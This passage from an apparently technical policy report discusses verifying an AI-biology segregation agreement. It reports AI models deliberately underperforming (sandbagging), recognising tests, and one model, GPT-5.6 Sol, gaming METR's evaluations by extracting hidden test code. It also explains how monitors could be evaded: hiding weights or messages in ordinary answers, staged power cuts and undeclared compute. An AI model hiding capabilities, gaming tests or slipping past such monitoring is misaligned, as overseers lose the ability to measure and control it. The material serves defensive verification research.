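States that stay out could undermine any such agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between only those two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose letting members buy AI chips freely, normally refusing sales to everyone else, and imposing sanctions if that is not enough. This would give hesitant states a practical reason to join.

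A segregation agreement could offer similar benefits, such as access to members' specialist models and contract laboratories. It would also restrict members less, because they could still develop and use every component separately, so a state would have less to gain by staying out. However, the export controls would be weaker, because laboratory robots come from many more suppliers than advanced chips do, and people can already download some biology models. Members could refuse orders from agents in countries outside the agreement, but they could not stop those countries from building their own automated laboratories.

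## Testing whether a model lacks a capability

The sample clause requires a list of models with enough biology knowledge to count as a component of the forbidden combination. Suppose the software company has removed biology from its planning agent's model and wants the verifier to keep the model off that list. A single genuine success on a test would prove that the model still has the capability. A failure could mean that the capability is missing, that the test was too weak to bring it out, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

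### An auditor's procedure

An auditor could narrow down these explanations in six steps:

1. **Fix the capability and the threshold.** "Knows biology" is too vague to test. The agreement could name ten laboratory procedures and ask whether the model can guide a technician who has never done them. It should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
2. **Test the version in use.** Results for an earlier version may not carry over. (Confirming that the operator really runs the tested version is a separate job, done at the data centre.) The auditor also needs a copy without refusals and filters, which could hide what the model can do. METR (2026) received such a "railfree" copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the ordinary one, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes biology tests of both.
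3. **Elicit.** Biologists and prompting specialists try hard to make the model succeed, using any tools that a real user could connect. They should test it with and without web search, because a model with no biology in its weights may still be able to follow a paper it finds.
4. **Fine-tune on a stated budget.** The auditor trains a copy on material from the missing field and measures how much capability comes back. The tests with tools then need repeating, because O'Brien and colleagues found in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments that none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieved information.
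5. **Compare with a model that never learned the material.** This helps to separate knowledge that the model had kept from knowledge that the auditor has just taught it.
6. **Report the budget with the result.** Readers need to know how many attempts, working hours and tokens went into a failure before they can judge what it means.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose the auditor makes 300 attempts and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

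p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor sees no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the model's success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success.

A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. If the true rate is 0.5%, all 300 attempts in an audit will fail about 22% of the time, but a user who tries 1,000 times is over 99% likely to succeed at least once. Making a thousand attempts is much easier if a computer can check the answers than if each attempt takes a week in a laboratory. The number of attempts in an audit should therefore depend on how many a violator could realistically make.

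The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the graders recognise every success:

| What the auditor did | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 300 independent attempts | 1.0% |
| 3,000 independent attempts | 0.1% |
| 300 independent attempts, with graders who miss a fifth of successes | 1.2% |
| 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks, when repeats of a task always give the same result | 26% |

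In the last row, the auditor effectively has only ten independent results. Repeating a question 30 times adds almost no information if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so an audit needs many different tasks.

The most important limit is that the bound applies only to attempts like those the auditor made, however many there are. A hostile user searches for the prompts and tools that work best, rather than sampling from a set of them as the auditor does. If someone later discovers a better way to prompt the model, the 300 failures don't bound how often that method will succeed.

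### What a fine-tuning budget rules out

A fine-tuning test shows how easily someone could restore a missing capability, but only up to the budget the tester chose. In the GRAM study, Roland and colleagues simulated an attacker with about half a million tokens from the removed field. This was about 1.3% of the text in that field that an ordinary model would have trained on at 800 million parameters, and about 0.2% at 5 billion.

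The attacker could go over this text up to 200 times, and the researchers kept the best result. The attacker therefore had plenty of computation but little text, perhaps the equivalent of fifty research papers. The test is good evidence about what someone with that much text could recover by this method, but it doesn't rule out recovery by someone with far more. Roland and colleagues call this attacker "a limited adversary" and expect partial recovery with substantially more data or computation, even from models whose developers filtered the training data.

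Unlearned knowledge can return after very little training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a small test model to suppress a secret, but one to three training steps on the secret brought it back. An unedited model took two steps to reach the same confidence, so the edits gave almost no protection. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also reports full recovery from a small number of relevant samples.

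The test's result depends heavily on the choice of samples. Irrelevant samples restored nothing in that study, and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that indirect substitutes for the removed examples recovered far less than the examples themselves. An auditor without the right samples could therefore mistake a hidden capability for a missing one. To prevent this, the agreement could require the operator to hand over the text it used for the removal, under the same security as other hazardous material.

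Restoring a capability by fine-tuning takes longer if the model was trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found filtered models about ten times more resistant than models treated with a leading unlearning method. In that study, the filtering removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

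Fine-tuning on this many tokens costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one fine-tuning run like O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $50 in computing time. If a model a hundred times larger needed the same number of tokens, the run would cost about $5,000.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on specialist biology models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They trained models without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the omitted proteins. This restored performance on the two tasks they tracked to the level of unfiltered models, for at most about $80 in computing time. A model with 3 billion parameters needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation as one with 150 million, so filtering is harder to undo in larger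 models, but someone with a modest grant could still afford to do it.

All these figures are for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Because the computation is cheap, a filtered model's protection comes mainly from how hard it is to get that data and expertise. An auditor's report should therefore list separately the amount and type of data, the cost of the computation and the hours of expert work.

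An evaluation should also report results for several budgets. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports seven, from 1 to 100 samples, so readers can see whether recovery is levelling off or still climbing. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses a single budget and claims only that its results rank the models, since a stronger attack would recover more from each.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

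Fine-tuning can teach a capability as well as uncover one. If the planning agent's model passes the biology test after training on ten million tokens of virology, it may have recovered hidden knowledge or learned the subject from that training. To tell the difference, the auditor can give the same training to a control, a similar model not previously trained on the subject. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares several unlearning methods with such a control. If the agent's model learns much faster than the control, it probably still had some of the knowledge. If both learn at the same speed, the removal worked about as well as never teaching the subject, although teaching it may still be easy.

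The auditor also needs a model known to have the capability, to check that the test works. Someone outside the test team could train that model to hide the capability and give it to the testers without telling them what was done. If they fail to bring the capability out, their failure with the agent's model is very weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

The main difficulty is getting a control model of the right size. O'Brien and colleagues have published filtered and unfiltered versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which auditors could use for practice. For a leading commercial model, an exact control would require a second full training run, so an auditor would probably have to compare two small models the company trained by the same methods, then assume the result holds for the large one.

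### When a model holds back

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors can detect a model that deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not deliberately underperform, but some had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the two underperforming models.

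After 160 hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the other two. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. An operator who wanted to deceive a verifier could do what the first team did.

Training was still the auditors' best tool. Training on a single correct example of a test task restored the full performance of every model that was holding back. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deception. Examples from other tasks did not reliably work, which is a serious problem for biology, where a correct example of the real task is itself dangerous. Auditors would rather train on a harmless substitute, but that might leave the dangerous capability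 hidden.

Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own. They also claim no statistical guarantees, because the study had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors.

A model might also hold back without being trained to, if it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models distinguished test transcripts from transcripts of real use well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a related signal inside all six models it examined. A simple classifier that read their internal activity could tell which of two prompts came from a test and which from real use more than 70% of the time.

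It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which editing a model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another experiment, with open-weight models, similar edits had little or no effect. Much of this research is about whether models behave well when tested, so it is only indirect evidence that they would fail a biology test on purpose.

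According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether its aims match its developers') because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Auditors under an agreement should also be free to report that they could not reach a conclusion. They could make tests harder to recognise by modelling the tasks on the agent's ordinary work, but they would need realistic examples from the operator.

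### METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

Measurement can also break down when a model tries too hard to succeed. METR sums up a model's abilities in a figure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the answer depended mainly on how it scored cheating:

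| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

In one case the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

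Suppose the agreement defined a planning agent as one with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that limit if cheating counted as failure and above it under either of the other scoring methods. Even the lowest estimate's interval includes 24 hours, so an auditor could not confidently place the model on either side of the limit.

The parties to an agreement would need to choose a scoring rule in advance. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for estimating how much honest work a model can do. For showing that a capability is absent, it would be safer to treat a doubtful attempt as a possible success. This would flag some harmless models, but a model that breaks into its own test has at least shown that it can get around a barrier.

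METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its competitors. It based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. Both are reasonable evidence when the developer cooperates, but a verifier who suspects the operator of cheating can't rely much on scores the operator supplies.

### Checking the training data instead

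An auditor could also look at how the operator made the model. A proof of training data would show that a given set of weights came from a given body of text. It could work as follows:

1. During training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals. It gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each saved copy and of the text that the model trained on in between. Any later change to a file would change its fingerprint.
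2. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy, and checks that the result closely matches the next.
3. The verifier searches the declared text for hazardous biology.

This evidence would not depend on the model's test results, so deliberate underperformance on tests would not defeat it. But checking only a sample of the training intervals would easily miss a small addition. Suppose training has 1,000 intervals and the operator hides half a million tokens of virology in one of them. A verifier who reruns 100 intervals repeats a tenth of the training but has only a 10% chance of including the one with the virology. The record also has to cover post-training, because a short run at the end could add whatever the earlier text lacked.

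Rival states could not easily use such a proof today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses repeating part of an operator's declared work to catch secret training. Both sides would have to trust the data centre that repeated the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They judged that most of the mechanisms in their survey needed years of research before they could be used. The exceptions are interviews and whistleblower programmes, which they expect to work well. The engineers who assembled the training data would be obvious people to interview.

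Even a perfect record would prove only which text the operator used, so the verifier would still have to find out what that text contained. If it included a billion tokens of hazardous biology and a filter caught 98% of them, the remaining 20 million would be about forty times as much material as the attacker had in the GRAM test. In their experiments with children's stories, Shilov and colleagues found that filtering quickly became less effective once even a few Spanish stories got through.

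Even short passages inside harmless documents can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. They therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. They also found that a fairly poor classifier can work well if the developer makes it stricter and accepts losing more harmless text, so mislabelling weakens a data check but does not make it useless.

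Synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, creates a further gap. Distilling the institute's biology model could teach the agent virology even if the training data contained no journal articles. Searching the data by source would find nothing suspicious, and searching by content would work only if it could detect the same facts in new wording. The verifier would need to know which model wrote the text and what that model had learned, which could mean checking a chain of earlier models.

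Leaving data out of training does not guarantee that a model lacks the related capability either. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their largest model, trained without viral proteins, could predict the effects of mutations. They could confirm a loss of this ability for only one family of viruses. For two other families, the model did almost as well as an unfiltered one, perhaps because it had learned enough from other proteins or because the unfiltered model also predicted poorly for those families.

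### What an auditor can sign

These limits leave an auditor able to sign some claims about the planning agent's model, but not the one the company most wants:

| Claim | Can an auditor sign it? |
|---|---|
| This version can guide a technician through a listed procedure. | Yes, after one success that an expert has confirmed |
| This version failed 300 independent attempts, so its success rate on attempts of this kind is probably below 1%. | Yes, with the tasks, prompts and tools attached |
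| After fine-tuning on this material, at this cost, it did no better than a model that never learned the subject. | Yes, with the budget and the control described |
| We found no hazardous biology in the training text that we examined. | Yes, with the share examined and the filter's error rate |
| This model lacks the capability. | No |
| Nobody could restore the capability. | No |

The certificate should include a date and the fingerprint of the weights, and it should lapse when the weights change or when someone publishes a clearly better way to bring out hidden capabilities. It should also specify the kind of violator the audit was designed to simulate. A fine-tuning budget of $10,000 might be a fair approximation of what a customer who wants to misuse the agent would spend. A state could spend thousands of times more and use its own biologists' unpublished data, so even a faultless audit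 would offer little reassurance about an operator backed by a government.

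## Checking what data centres and networks are doing

An auditor's certificate applies to one version of the planning agent's model, but the software company could have that version tested and then run another. Suppose the company runs its agent in a single data centre and claims: "This site runs only the declared model, and it is not connected to that laboratory." The verifier would have to establish four things:

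- **The chips are known.** The verifier has a complete list of the AI chips at the site.
- **The model is the declared one.** The chips run the weights that the auditor tested, with no undeclared additions.
- **The traffic record is complete.** Nothing enters or leaves the site without leaving a trace that the verifier can check.
- **There is no undeclared work.** The declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

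Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in a similar way and add the search for hidden sites. They point out that a cheater needs to defeat only one part of the system and will choose the weakest. If a verifier would catch undeclared work 95% of the time at a known site but only 20% at a hidden one, a cheater would use a hidden site, and the system as a whole would have about a 20% chance of catching them.

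### Fingerprints and attestation

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of the tested model, a program at the data centre calculates the fingerprint of the weights in use, and the verifier compares the two.

A matching fingerprint proves that the company has the right file, but not that its chips are running it. The company could give the program a copy of that file to read while the chips run something else. An adapter also leaves the main model's fingerprint unchanged, so the company would have to declare every adapter separately. Many operators convert weights to a more compact number format to save memory, which changes the fingerprint even though the model behaves almost the same. Each approved format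 would need its own test and fingerprint.

Attestation connects the fingerprint to a particular chip:

1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows it to load only approved system software.
2. That software calculates the fingerprints of the program and weights that the chip is about to run.
3. The chip signs the result with a secret key stored inside it. The signature also covers a fresh random number from the verifier, so the company cannot send an old statement again.
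4. The verifier checks the signature against a list of genuine chips.

The verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and trust that the key has stayed secret. Baker and colleagues think current AI chips are unlikely to deserve that trust. In 2020, for example, researchers used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

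Attestation is also harder between rivals, because the United States would have to trust Chinese chips, or China would have to trust American ones. But it gives the most direct view of what a chip is doing. All the methods described below have to infer this from outside the chip.

### Recomputation and random checks

A verifier who does not trust the company's chips can rerun some of the company's computing jobs on other machines. The company keeps the inputs, outputs, random numbers and software version for each job, and gives the verifier fingerprints of these records. The verifier picks some jobs at random, and the company sends the full records to a facility that both sides trust. There the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the company guards the exits to limit what information can leave.

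The formula used for the auditor's 300 failed attempts also gives the chance of finding a false record. If 1% of the work is undeclared, 300 random checks will find some of it with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This probability depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, so 300 checks work as well for a billion jobs as for a million.

The calculation assumes that the verifier samples from a pool that includes the undeclared work. If the company leaves a job off its list, checking the list will never reveal it. The pool therefore has to come from something the company can't edit, such as a record of all traffic leaving the site.

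Random checks are also bad at catching rare events. If one message in a million is a forbidden order to the laboratory, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling can show that a site is not spending much of its time on undeclared work, but catching forbidden orders for experiments requires a barrier that examines every message.

Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. The facility therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest company could try to hide changes within that tolerance or fake records of work it never did.

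### A protocol for auditing fine-tuning and inference

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, published a working version of this method in March 2026. Their system, AFTUNE, lets a cloud company's customer check that the company trained and ran a model as agreed, without seeing the weights. It combines all three techniques:

1. The cloud company publishes a fingerprint of the starting model, and the customer keeps fingerprints of the training data.
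2. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, such as four layers of the network over eight training steps. It stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their fingerprints to the customer.
3. Once training is over, the customer chooses some blocks to check. The company could not have known which ones when it submitted the fingerprints.
4. An attested program repeats those blocks in a protected area of an ordinary processor at the company's site. The customer learns only whether the results match.

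The division into blocks makes this practical. The protected area in the tests had only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model but enough for a block. Training even a small image model entirely inside a protected area took about 31 times as long as usual.

The researchers measured these costs for two language models:

| Model | Extra training time | Extra time to answer | Time to check one training block |
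|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 18–36% | 4–14% | 21–76 seconds |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 11–28% | 7–15% | 30–122 seconds |

Larger blocks make training faster but take longer to check. The records also take up a lot of storage. In one configuration, the 14-billion-parameter model needed 206 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 100 terabytes.

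How well the checks work depends on how the company cheats and which blocks the verifier checks. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a company that skipped half the training steps. If the company instead replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking 20% of the blocks at random would have only a 35.9% chance of catching it. Checking 10% of the blocks, but only those where training data enters the network, would raise that chance to 97.8%.

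Anyone verifying an agreement would have to detect much smaller additions. Suppose the software company secretly trained its agent once on the 512 virology passages that Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker. At 16 passages per step and eight steps per block, the passages would fit into four of the blocks where data enters. Checking a tenth of all the blocks where data enters would find at least one of those four about 34% of the time, and checking half would find one about 94% of the time. AFTUNE does not assess the content of declared text, so these figures apply only if the company left the passages out of its declaration.

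Rounding errors can also make ordinary answers harder to check. In a common 16-bit number format, they were large enough to hide deliberate changes to the model's calculations. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory. They also assume that the protected processor is secure. That is reasonable for a customer worried about being overcharged, but a state that controls both the building and the processor would be a much stronger opponent.

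### A tap on every cable

In June 2026 a different group proposed a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre without relying on any processor that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, call it a Secure Gateway Device. In their main design it sits just inside the site, between the point where incoming messages are decrypted and the internal network that leads to the chips. Messages leaving the site pass through it in the opposite direction:

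1. The device replaces the technical details that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because these could carry a hidden message. The replacements are random numbers to which both sides contribute, so neither can choose them.
2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.
3. It calculates fingerprints of the messages' contents and sends only these to the verifier.
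4. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the light in the relevant fibres. The company can confirm that only fingerprints go to the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the device calculated them correctly.
5. Later, the verifier picks a fingerprint and the company has to produce the matching data. The trusted facility repeats the work to see whether the declared model really gives that output.

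This provides the complete pool that random checks need. If the company sends out the results of a secret job, the verifier already has their fingerprint, and the company must either reveal the data or fail the check.

The company would have to keep the data, but storage is cheap compared with AI chips. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. This is less than 1% of the cost of such a site. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of fingerprints, or considerably less if messages were grouped together.

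The design has gaps that matter for segregation. It fingerprints the contents of messages but not their headers, which contain the addresses. To show that the site isn't connected to the laboratory, the verifier would also need a record of addresses, or a short list of permitted addresses that the device enforces. The design also does little about hidden information coming in. The biology model's answers could reach the agent hidden in an ordinary customer's question, and the device would fingerprint the question without detecting them.

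The device also doesn't directly prevent secret work inside the site, only the export of the results. An agent that worked in secret for a month might need to send out just one short instruction. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding more taps between the chips to catch this. So far they have simulated the device in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that banks and armies already use hardware fast enough for the separate parts, and they expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

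### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A tap can't block the model's answers, because the site exists to deliver them. Someone who controls the servers could therefore smuggle out the biology model's weights by encoding them in the word choices of thousands of answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, November 2025) showed how to limit such leaks.

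A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one using random numbers. Those numbers normally come from a starting value called a seed. A verifier who has the model, the question and the seed can predict almost every token of an honest answer. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens were uncertain, because of rounding differences.

The verifier runs the model once over the finished answer, which is several times faster than generating it, and flags tokens that are implausible given the seed. If only two tokens would be acceptable at some point, the choice between them can carry at most one bit of hidden information, and if only one would be acceptable, that token can't carry any.

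With a 30-billion-parameter model, this reduced the information an attacker could hide in the answers to less than 0.5% of what they could otherwise carry. At a site that sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its summary but as 0.01% in its main text.

Cankaya and colleagues apply the same leakage rate, about 0.1 bits per token, to a much larger site. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel could carry 40 megabits per second, enough to remove a terabyte in under three days. Most of the difference from the smaller site comes from the volume of text, which would be roughly 140 terabytes a day. A limit on leakage per token therefore protects a large data centre much less than a small one.

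The remedy is to make the model's calculations exactly repeatable, which leaves no rounding differences to hide anything in. Cankaya and colleagues cite several groups that have done this on fixed hardware and software, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published its code. The company being checked would have to record exactly how it grouped requests and which software it used, and the verifier would have to repeat the work under the same conditions.

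Rinberg and colleagues designed their method for a company defending itself against an intruder, so they assume that the log and the checking server are honest. Under an agreement, the company itself is the suspect, so the gateway device would have to supply the log. The verifier would also need some control over the seeds, because a company that chose them freely could search for ones that produced the message it wanted.

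Short messages would still get through. At 0.1 bits per token, an instruction of 100 characters fits into 8,000 tokens of ordinary answers, which the larger site produces in a tiny fraction of a second. Faked hardware failures could carry about another thousand bits a day, enough for one such instruction. The laboratory guards against these messages, as against other covert channels, by requiring a signature.

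### Cameras and seals

A tap is useless if the company can run another cable around it, so Cankaya and colleagues assume somebody monitors the building. An inspector would first trace every cable from the chips to the outside wall and check the layout against the company's plan. They would then close unused sockets and equipment cabinets with numbered seals that break visibly when opened, and place cameras over the doors, the cable ducts and the gateway device.

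Seals and cameras reveal tampering but don't prevent it, so their value depends on how soon somebody checks them. If an inspector checks a seal once a month, a new cable could go unnoticed for weeks, while an alarm that sounds when the seal breaks could alert the verifier within seconds. The company also controls the building's electricity and maintenance, so it might disable the cameras and alarms together by staging a power cut. This is another reason for the laboratory's gateway to reject orders whenever the monitoring signal fails.

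The inspector must also look for ways to send data out other than through network cables. A small radio transmitter could send short messages, and researchers have sent signals through power lines and by heat. Finding every such route may be impossible in a building that the other side designed, but sending a large model out through one of them would be very slow.

The monitoring equipment also makes the monitored side suspicious, because a rival's camera or network tap could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, published designs, scan each device before installation, and take apart a random sample.

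### Accounting for computation

Compute accounting subtracts the work a company declares from the work its chips could have done. The verifier estimates how long the declared jobs should have taken and how much power they should have used, then looks for a gap between those estimates and readings from on-site sensors, which measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals.

Suppose the site has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, and uses them at 40% of that rate. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the total is

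10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 operations

If the declared jobs account for only 95% of about 10^25 operations, about 5 × 10^23 operations are unaccounted for. The MIRI draft treaty requires approval for training runs of more than 10^22 operations, so these could include an undeclared run fifty times the threshold.

The company could easily create this 5% gap by saying that its chips ran at 38% of their full speed when they really ran at 40%. To challenge that figure, the verifier would need to know how efficiently those jobs can run on that equipment, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. The verifier also has to trust the sensors and check by recomputation that the declared jobs are real.

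Accounting is even less effective for checking segregation. By the usual rule of thumb, the longest fine-tuning attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, with 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion parameters, takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. The missing 5% would be enough for roughly 40,000 such runs. Accounting can therefore expose a large secret training project, but not the small amount of work that might restore a forbidden capability to the agent.

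### Six layers or one locked device

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining them. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle check the whole claim by itself:

| Layer | What it could contribute in the example | Readiness in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of which model ran | Some exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
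| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared jobs | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs of undeclared work | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | An engineer's report of a secret link | Almost ready to use; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
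| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | Used in other fields; success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence of hidden sites | Already in use; hard for outsiders to check |

The RAND working paper offers plausible ways to address every difficulty it identifies, but sets no dates. It concludes that cheats will probably be able to get around the technical layers until there has been substantial research, testing by hostile experts and construction of equipment. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. The paper is based on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

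Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more specific proposal that overlaps with the second layer. Each server or group of chips would have a secure device that can check the data passing through it against rules. The guarantees are called "flexible" because engineers could update the rules later. Early versions put more emphasis on a locked enclosure that stops the chips from working if they break a rule or someone tampers with the enclosure.

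A lock could make segregation much quicker to enforce. It might stop the software company's servers from loading an undeclared model or contacting an unlisted address, without waiting for an inspector. But whoever controls the rules could also shut down a rival's data centres. Proposals to reduce this danger would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

The six layers protect better against an unexpected flaw than FlexHEGs alone. If someone defeats a FlexHEG design, every site that uses it may become vulnerable at once, but an engineer could still report the violation and a power meter could show extra work. The layers are largely but not fully independent. Taps and sensors might contain parts from the same factory, and both depend on the same inspectors to find an unlisted cable. A sensible agreement could use FlexHEGs as one layer and keep the others.

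Practical trials have been much narrower than either scheme. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. AFTUNE has since added measurements on real processors. Both involved willing parties, so neither shows how well the methods would work against a state that wanted to cheat.

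### Hidden sites and links between people

Everything so far applies to sites the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues suggest finding others by tracking AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed. The verifier would keep a register of chips and visit a random sample to confirm that they are where their owners say. Satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers could help find data centres whose chips never entered the register.

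The formula for random checks shows that small diversions are much harder to catch than large ones. If 1,000 chips out of a million have disappeared, about 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 16 have disappeared, it would take almost 190,000 checks for a 95% chance. The whole six-layer scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, because a project of that size is hard to hide and watching smaller ones would intrude on ordinary computer owners.

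That scale suits an agreement about training the most powerful models, but segregation also has to cover small systems. A single server with eight chips can run many capable models and would fit in a cupboard at the contract laboratory. As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights so that only registered chips with working safeguards can decrypt them. This could protect the institute's biology model if no unencrypted copy had ever left the institute, but it would not restrict models that anyone can download.

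Equipment at the data centre also can't detect links made by people. If a customer forwarded the agent's plan to the laboratory, the tap would correctly show that the site never contacted the laboratory, even though the two were working together.

The laboratory's own records would be more useful here. The trusted facility could compare the wording of each order with the agent's recorded answers. This would catch a customer who pasted in the agent's text, but probably not one who rewrote it. If the customer rewrote the text, the verifier would have to rely on the laboratory's staff to question the order, or on someone involved to report it.

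## Auditors' access, independence and secrecy

An agreement needs human auditors as well as equipment that records a data centre's traffic, because some checks require interviews, such as asking a laboratory manager why she approved an order. The auditors' conclusions depend on how much the operator lets them see and how freely they can report it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits of leading AI companies by how far the conclusion relies on trusting the company. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

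| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with filters on and off; selected documents | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and nobody is actively deceiving them |
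| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related messages; any process they choose | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and chips to take apart | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

The researchers estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

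In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 requires automatic monitoring of a whole company and compute accounting good enough to expose undisclosed training. AAL-4 adds trustworthy hardware attestation, formally verified logging software and several audit teams that share no dependencies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic, given how easily attackers have broken existing attestation hardware.

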